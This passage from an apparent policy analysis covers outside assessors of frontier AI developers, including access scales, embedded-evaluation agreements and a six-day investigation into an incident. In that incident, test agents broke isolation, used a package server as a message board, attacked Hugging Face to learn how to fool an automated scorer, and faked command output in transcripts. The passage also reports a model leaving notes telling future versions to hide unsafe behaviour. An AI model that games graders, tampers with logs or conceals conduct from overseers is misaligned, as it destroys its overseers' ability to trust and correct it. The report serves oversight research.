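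Apollo asks for access to raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. It wants assessors to be able to use any method the developer has for suppressing the model's awareness of tests. It also proposes access parity, under which outside assessors would get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the outside assessors don't need it.

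The evidence that traces are incomplete is strong. The o3 experiment is weaker support for full white-box access, because the researchers edited the model's written text and did not need to read its activations. Tools for reading activations also make mistakes. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, probes (small programs trained to recognise deception in a model's activations) correctly identified one underperforming model but also wrongly flagged honest ones, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Apollo goes too far when it says that assessors must assume awareness always affects black-box results. It also specialises in these tests and would gain from the access it recommends.

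Even a reliable finding of awareness would mainly be evidence about the model. It becomes evidence of under-testing if the developer relied on a conduct test without checking for awareness when it had the means to check. Access parity would help an assessor repeat a careful developer's checks. But under parity alone, a developer that never looked inside its model would owe assessors no internal access, so Apollo's minimum list matters more than the parity rule for catching the least careful companies.

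### Two scales for describing access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They also define three access levels, which are their interpretation of "appropriate" access in the EU's voluntary code.

Even the lowest level, AL1, goes well beyond the public interface. The assessor gets checkpoints, a version of the model that does not refuse requests, reasoning traces, a way to switch the filters off, and at least 20 business days. The developer also supplies an outline of the training data, details of its safeguards and statements about its own test results. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, and expect it to reveal only obvious problems. AL2, meant for models with a significant jump in ability, adds fine-tuning on the assessor's own data, word probabilities and a detailed description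 of the developer's test methods. AL3, for cases where a release decision depends on the results, adds activations, fuller control over further training, complete internal test reports and transcripts, and more than 20 days. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought that developers could already offer AL2, and that no outside assessor had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

One kind of access cannot fully replace another. An assessor with the full training data may still find it very hard to detect a hidden trigger from outside, and an assessor with only three days can make little use of a large set of internal documents. Access to word probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because they give a more precise estimate from fewer runs.

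The order of the levels is less convincing for detecting weak elicitation. At AL1 the assessor learns which tools the released model has, but sees the design of the developer's harness only at AL3, along with the most sensitive internals. Given how much the harness changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, an assessor who suspects weak elicitation should ask for the harness early. Charnock and colleagues allow for this, saying that companies need not offer the same depth of access on every dimension.

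Brundage and colleagues start by asking how much confidence a reader can place in an assessor's conclusion. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

| Level | What it requires | Conclusion it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks with one system; queries to several versions, reasoning traces, a few documents, interviews with key staff | The assessor found no glaring faults in the system it tested | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice |
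| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; grey-box access to key systems, samples of test logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | The assessor reproduced some of the developer's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision as staff make it | Assessors would have noticed most concealment and any large undisclosed training run | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
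| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams; tamper-evident records, hardware tests, unannounced inspections | The developer's claims hold even if it is trying hard to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

The most important step for detecting under-testing is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, the assessor takes the developer's statements largely at face value and is likely to miss abilities that only strong elicitation would reveal. At AAL-2, the assessor relies mainly on direct evidence and can detect carelessness or cherry-picked results. Repeating a weak test would only confirm its result, so the assessor can detect weak elicitation only through the other work AAL-2 requires, including checks for sandbagging and extensive attempts to go beyond standard tests.

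Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness". A company may have a well-controlled flagship model and a riskier research model that only its staff use. An assessor at AAL-1 could examine the flagship thoroughly without learning whether the company tested the other model at the right stage.

AAL-2 could be enough to catch a hasty company that keeps honest records. AAL-3 and AAL-4 deal mostly with fraud and would matter if governments had to verify a treaty. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They put AAL-3 at early 2027 and AAL-4 at late 2027 at best. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 about $1 million or more, but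 they call these figures very uncertain.

### Measuring what access is worth

Neither scale comes with a measurement of how much each step helps. In a paper that appeared on 25 November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this for three audit tasks. They describe an assessor's resources as r = (ℓ, n, p), where ℓ is the depth of access, n is the number of queries or transcripts, and p is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe, here a small neural network, that acts as the assessor. At ℓ = 0 the assessor sees only the model's output. At ℓ = 1 it also sees the raw score or word probabilities behind that output, and each higher value adds one hidden layer, starting with the layer nearest the output.

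The probe h uses everything the assessor can see, S, to compute an estimate h(S) of a property ψ, such as whether a reply is a lie. The researchers train it on cases where they know ψ and score it on new cases. They repeat this with several probe designs for each combination of resources, r, and call the best score P(r). A level curve joins all the combinations with the same P(r). If a curve connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, the assessor can make up for less access with more queries. If it runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the score.

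The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups, defined as Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the outputs alone.

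In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random dishonest response above a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped little beyond about 100 per model.

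The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, some of whose replies were lies. Giving the probe the hidden layer nearest the output raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but 0.08 for Google's Gemma, where the probe already did well from the replies alone.

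The probes did far worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie they did about as well as guessing. More data often made these results worse, and for that kind of lie so did access to more layers, probably because the probes had learned details of the lies in their training set.

The study's design limits what its results show about under-testing. The researchers knew the right answers and had many labelled examples, which an assessor of a new model would not have. The models in the first two tasks had only five input features. The study measured compute by the size of the probe, so its finding that compute added little to lie detection does not show how many tokens an assessor needs to run a model through a long cyberattack. The charts of level curves show the best of 64 runs, chosen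 using the test data, which makes the results look better than they should. The study did not cover training data, documents or staff, although Goyal and colleagues say that their method could extend to other resources.

### How much can an assessor do from outside?

In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a working auditor of algorithms, disputes Casper and colleagues' call for deeper access. The blogger argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave the reasons to the engineers who fix it. The blogger works from historical records of how an algorithm treated real people, and sees little value in trying to understand how it "thinks". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the necessary minimum. They see advantages in being able to query an AI system repeatedly and get answers that reflect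 how it would behave in practice, but they leave open when an assessor needs more.

These arguments are strongest for systems already in use, where an auditor can examine thousands of past decisions. An unreleased model has no such record, and the concern may be a single attack that succeeds after many failures. Even finding out whether something is wrong then requires a difficult search. The o3 experiment also weakens the claim that a model's answers to queries reflect its real behaviour, at least when the model may treat the queries as a test.

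A good deal of evidence, though, suggests that assessors can detect weak elicitation without seeing a model's internals. The two settings that transformed GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle scores were available to any paying programmer, and a larger token budget, which helped models attack simulated networks, requires no access to internals either. An assessor with an unrestricted version of the model, a strong harness, plenty of computing power and a month could probably find most of an honest model's hidden ability. The fairness task also supports this view, since ability, like fairness, shows in a model's outputs. But the comparison is loose, because ordinary queries are enough to estimate an average, while finding a model's best performance takes skill and luck.

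Outside methods are weakest when the model or the developer may be deceptive. The black-box methods that Taylor and colleagues tried failed when a model imitated a weaker one, and outputs alone were useless in the substituted-answer task. Goyal and colleagues also cite a contest by Marks and colleagues in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to queries failed. Both contests involved few teams, so neither gives a reliable success rate.

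Diminishing returns therefore matter when deciding how deeply an assessor should examine the model, but they are a weak argument against access in general. An assessor who has studied the model's fourth hidden layer may learn almost nothing more from the fifth, but neither layer contains the dates of the developer's tests or the list of risks it decided to skip. If a developer will grant only limited access, an assessor looking for under-testing should ask first for the unrestricted model, the harness, the test logs and enough time, and then for activations if the safety claim depends on the model's behavior.

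That order of priorities is an inference, because none of these studies measured how often assessors catch a developer testing too little. A contest like the one Taylor and colleagues ran could measure this. One team would test several models, deliberately under-testing some, and other teams with different combinations of model access, documents and interviews would try to identify which.

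## How does an assessor work inside a company?

An assessor usually has to work in a developer's offices to see test calendars and unfinished models and to talk frankly with the staff who run the tests. This kind of on-site work grew quickly in 2026. Some assessors went for a few days to answer one question, others joined a company for weeks or months, and one team has started work at Anthropic with no reported end date. The length of the stay and the company's terms of access both affect which kinds of under-testing an assessor can find.

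### Visits, placements and a lasting presence

A visit of a few days suits an investigation of a past incident. For example, the three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in could concentrate on one set of events. A short visit is a poor way to look for under-testing in general, because the visitors see what the company has had time to prepare and leave before it tests its next model.

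A placement of weeks or months gives assessors time to run experiments and follow up on what they find. METR lists two early placements among its publications. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI. But a company that knows when the assessors will leave can delay an awkward test until they are gone.

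A long-term placement is the arrangement most like government supervision of banks. Anthropic made this comparison, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), noting that regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they affect the public. A long stay helps reveal under-testing because a skipped test leaves little trace, and an assessor who has watched a company prepare three models is more likely to notice a step missing from the fourth.

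The comparison makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is, though. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while METR has six people. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He also says that two-person security audits find real faults in the areas they cover, so his objection is mainly to treating a small team's findings as a verdict on the whole company.

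### From an early offer to the September pledges

METR suggested a modest version of the idea some time before the companies took it up. In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee doubted that any outside organisation could yet audit the company properly. METR replied that developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than its own capacity. It listed several arrangements that would take little of its staff's time, including one in which a METR employee would work inside a developer and observe its processes. METR also worried about giving companies undeserved credit, and did not want people to believe that it officially oversaw the developers and would raise the alarm if something went badly wrong.

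Much of METR's work for Anthropic over the following period consisted of reviewing documents, including several risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing. A reviewer who sees only the report can find weak arguments in it but cannot find test results that it leaves out.

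The incidents of summer 2026 changed what the companies were willing to promise. On 28 July, METR outlined the questions that an outside investigation of a misbehaving AI agent should answer and the access it might need. Tom's Guide summarises the method as examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly and pledged to embed independent assessors with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

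Anthropic acted first, naming Accenture on 18 September, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

### What the agreements grant

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broad role for embedded assessors. They can observe training, speak with staff and follow the decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models. Faculty's tasks include trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment (whether they act as their developer intends) and testing their safeguards. Anthropic said it was still working out many of the details. Accenture promised a dedicated team to work alongside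 Anthropic's own.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's aim as closing the gap between what assessors understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Infobae reports that Anthropic staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

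Most of Anthropic's other outside assessors will not work on these terms. The company sorts assessors into three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Employee-level access is therefore limited to a chosen assessor, and for now it covers six people.

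OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different subject. It says they will receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for each assessor at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will examine the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and correct faults, and will publish some of its findings.

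| Assessor and developer | Length | Team | Models | Documents and records | Contact with staff | What the developer withholds or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | From October; no end date reported | Six people | Access through internal tools, broadly as for Anthropic's risk teams | Internal systems, broadly as for Anthropic's risk teams | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture |
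| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Not reported | A dedicated team; size not reported | Models during training | Decisions about building and deployment | Direct | Details still open in September |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each | Tests of the system that monitors OpenAI's agents | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Escorted visits; devices had to stay on site |
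| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Six people | Selected public and unreleased models, including checkpoints | Relevant code, training data, test results, monitoring records | Approved employees; Apollo may suggest others | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; some material for technical, security or property reasons |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | A handful, at least one of them internal only, with raw reasoning | Selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts, safety case documents | Not reported, beyond a point of contact | OpenAI decides on every request for more |
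| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Relevant checkpoints from one training run | Transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Not reported | Other training runs, in the first phase |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Interpretability researchers | Internals of models, including during training | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not reported |

The two companies differ most in what they open to assessors by default. Anthropic's staff may share anything with METR unless it falls into an excluded category, while OpenAI's assessors may see what their agreement covers and must ask for the rest. This matters for under-testing because an assessor can't ask for a document without suspecting that it exists. Suppose a company's staff had written a memo explaining why they dropped a test. An assessor working under Anthropic's terms might come across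 it while reading about something else, but one working under OpenAI's terms would probably need a colleague to mention it first.

OpenAI's agreements are stronger in some other respects. Four organisations with different skills get access at once, and their tasks are unusually concrete. Apollo will receive the tools and computing power to run its own tests, which should help with weak elicitation. The table compares only what the agreements promise, and practice may differ. METR has already published an assessment under the Anthropic agreement, whereas Transluce's pilot is only now due to begin.

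### An engagement, step by step

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most complete public account of how a placement is supposed to work. The terms of the other agreements cover the steps it leaves out.

The assessor and the company first agree on the question the assessment will answer. Transluce's question is how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce will review the tests' scope and quality, so its pilot is a direct check for under-testing in these areas.

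Apollo and OpenAI agreed on four claims for Apollo to check:

1. Training did not encourage subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control.
2. Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

A record with no attempts is weak evidence if OpenAI could not have detected one, so the third claim needs support from the fourth. Apollo also has to judge whether the evaluations in the second claim were strong, since a weak test would find nothing even in a dangerous model. OpenAI has some reason to worry about the first claim. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising its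 future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

A precise claim gives an assessor something specific to disprove, and the public can later check whether the assessor addressed it. But such claims also limit what the assessor looks for. If OpenAI overlooked a danger in its testing, it may well have missed that danger when negotiating the claims too. Transluce has slightly more room to find such a gap because it is also assessing the scope of OpenAI's evaluations, though only for alignment.

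OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot starts, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is reasonable, since these people will see unreleased models, but a company could use the same power to keep out an assessor who has been an effective critic. The published terms do not require OpenAI to explain a rejection, so the public would depend on Transluce to report one.

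**Workspace and devices.** OpenAI will provide Transluce's staff with a temporary workspace, computers and other infrastructure. It also covers computing costs, but Transluce accepts no payment. The summer pilot was stricter: researchers from METR and Redwood worked under escort, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Companies worry that assessors might take secrets to rivals. Having assessors use company devices makes this harder, but it also lets the company control which software they can run and, in principle, see which files they open. An assessor investigating possible concealment might not want the company to know where the investigation is heading.

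Transluce will start with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning. It can also review many transcripts from past training and testing, along with the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. It may run some of its own tests. What it learns from one source can raise questions about another. For example, if a document claims that a model rarely cheats, Transluce can check whether the transcripts support the claim, then try to make the model cheat in a situation that OpenAI did not test.

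Transluce can't publish results about the internal-only models, so its public report will cover only released models. This is a serious limit for anyone concerned about testing at the wrong stage. OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive the full version.

Assessors often learn what access they need only after they start. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more at any point, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, whether OpenAI agreed, and how any refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests, because a long list of refusals would be embarrassing. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also limits the reasons for refusing. OpenAI can withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. This rule is sensible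 but hard to enforce, since a document that would embarrass OpenAI may also contain real trade secrets, and Apollo can't judge a document it hasn't seen.

Employees can tell an assessor what documents leave out. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If someone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement called an attestation.

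Relations between OpenAI's staff and outside assessors were already tense. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. A list of approved contacts may reassure the people on it that they have permission to talk, but it doesn't help the person an assessor most needs to meet, an employee who is not on the list and knows about a test that went wrong.

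If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, Transluce first raises it with its point of contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly if the earlier steps are not enough.

An assessor at the invented developer from earlier, which scored 30 with a plain harness and could have scored 60 with a strong one, might read the log, see that staff allowed only 20 steps, and ask for the strong harness. The company might refuse, saying the harness is a trade secret. If the assessor's contact upholds the refusal, executives take a week to reply, and the committee needs another week, a third of a six-week pilot is gone. The assessor might do better to spend those two weeks building a passable harness and report the refusal. Escalation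 is therefore more useful to Apollo, which has four months, than to Transluce. In either case the final decision rests within OpenAI's own structure, because no outside body can order the company to share anything.

### METR's fuller design

In October, METR proposed two kinds of on-site work. An alignment assessment would look for signs that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and a control or monitor assessment would test whether the company would catch a model that misbehaved. For experiments on unreleased models, METR's ideal is employee-like access to training code and simulation tools.

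METR and OpenAI plan an alignment assessment that covers part of this work. OpenAI explicitly wants METR to look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and repeat and refine its searches and experiments. It can send prompts to relevant checkpoints, read transcripts of the model's attempts at training tasks and tests, and see OpenAI's records of monitoring for misbehaviour. This access gives METR an unusually good opportunity to find under-testing before the model's release.

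OpenAI's list for METR does not mention training code or simulation tools, though the company says that assessors can receive source code where their work needs it. METR could use checkpoints from different times to show that a model began to deceive its users halfway through training. To find out why, it might have to change the training rewards, retrain a copy of the model from an earlier checkpoint, and see whether the deception still appeared. That requires the code, the training environments and a lot of computing power. John Steidley of Palisade Research says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that an assessor needs training data and logs to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down.

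The other gap is that METR's first phase covers a single run. OpenAI chose its largest, which is sensible because the most capable models probably carry the most risk. However, this risks the "portfolio blindness" that Brundage and colleagues warned of, because the agreement gives METR no reason to look at the smaller models that staff use every day. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to its ideal, since its team uses the same tools as an internal risk group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

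### Does OpenAI's programme meet Altman's promise?

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argues that interviews matter because staff help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objects that none of the assessors can read what employees say to one another on the company's internal Slack.

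Slack messages could be particularly useful for finding under-testing. A final report may record only that staff completed an evaluation, while their messages from that week may show them arguing about whether to extend the deadline or discard a bad result. The messages would also be among the hardest records for a company to share, because employees use chat for personal matters, legal questions and discussions of customers. A company could share only its testing teams' channels, which would protect much of the private material and still give assessors a good view of how the tests were done.

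Transluce, which has little reason to belittle an agreement it has just negotiated, says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo considers its terms a first step and asks for access equal to an employee's, including all relevant data, logs and documents, so that its assessment would hold up even if a developer tried to hide something unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

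OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

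The lack of standards is a good reason to start with pilots, but it does not explain why OpenAI's pilots are so much narrower than Altman's pledge. He had already defined the access he was promising by what an employee can see. Anthropic acknowledged the same lack of standards in September and gave METR much broader access a month later. OpenAI may also want to learn how to protect its secrets before it gives a larger group freer access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. OpenAI's programme can fairly be described as giving assessors serious access to selected material, while the company still decides where they may look.

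### AEF-1 and the search for common terms

Assessors have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of assessors, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for their work. The forum's chair, according to NPR, is Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. Transluce's announcement already discloses such conditions, including what its staff may see, who pays, who approves the team and what it may not publish.

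The standard is useful because the word "embedded" covers arrangements as different as METR's at Anthropic and Goodfire's at OpenAI. If assessors describe their conditions under common headings, readers can see that one team chose its own questions while another needed permission for each interview. A common minimum also helps assessors negotiate. An assessor who is alone in asking for better terms can lose the work to a less demanding rival, but a company will find it harder to reject conditions that most good assessors require.

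AEF-1 sets a minimum for assessors' working conditions, but it does not settle how much of a company's chat an on-site assessor should be able to read, or which employees the assessor may interview. It therefore contradicts OpenAI's statement about standards less than it may seem to. Anthropic wrote in September that there were still no standards for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report their findings. The forum's members also have an interest in terms that favour assessors, so developers may well want a say in any detailed standard. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on 18 September about assessors' independence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter called for assessors that developers neither own nor govern and that have no other significant business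 with them.

On-site assessment may spread through the assessors as well as through standards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture's arrangement is not exclusive and that the firm will do similar work for other developers. Anthropic is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. By signing, the four promised to work with independent assessors, but as of 4 December 2026 none appears to have announced an agreement for assessors to work on site.

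## What have assessors found once inside?

Assessors had finished several jobs inside OpenAI and Anthropic before the November agreements. The best documented is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, because the assessors published a long account of their work, including their mistakes.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under a contract with METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, and the company invited them back twice in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to hide what they did. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose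 in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company responded. The assessors took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

The incident began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. Some of the specified flaws can't be exploited, and agents that got stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave one another messages on a server that supplied them with software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

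The assessors found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked and how to fool it, not to get the answers. News reports had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. If the agents had submitted the forged flags, the test would have credited them with break-ins they had not achieved.

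The assessors needed three visits mainly because their first data were incomplete.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries | What the assessors understood by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | 1.2 million | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
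| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The course of the agents' large joint projects, and successful tampering with transcripts |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much of the board's activity these covered, the assessors drew random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the 285 transcripts held only about 30% of the activity. In the final set, the assessors traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and they estimate that it holds slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. An assessor looking for under-testing could use the same method by drawing a random sample of jobs from a company's computing records and asking for the test log behind each one.

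The missing data had caused misunderstandings. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent coordinating the work of hundreds of others, but until the third visit the assessors thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could have read all this material in six days. The assessors gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR considers these agents much less reliable than human researchers. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one described a disguised attack on Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

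Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the assessors could not rule out that it was misleading them, although they noticed no case of this. Using another developer's model would have reduced that worry, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its raw transcripts. The assessors' broad findings about the message board are fairly secure because they had the messages themselves, but their figures for how many agents had a given motive depend much more on Sol's judgement.

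### Two accounts of the same break-in

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. In both accounts, the unreleased research model drove the attack, agents cooperated through an improvised message board, and impossible tasks pushed them towards cheating. OpenAI adds that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI and the assessors also both found that agents tried to fool automated graders but showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers. The assessors worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew on their findings, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent investigations.

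The accounts of the motive for the attack differ mostly in emphasis. OpenAI wrote that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The assessors had Sol classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or past attempts for about 30%. METR acknowledges that its staff had no time to check these labels carefully.

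The disagreement over tampering is more serious. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The assessors found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had faked the output of a command. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes they found were small, obvious experiments. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from the transcripts it gave the assessors, but neither account establishes whether they do. This matters for any audit that checks a developer's tests by reading the logs, because the assessor needs to know that the model under test could not edit them.

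OpenAI's account also covers subjects that the assessors had agreed not to examine. During one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server. It made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the break-out began the next day.

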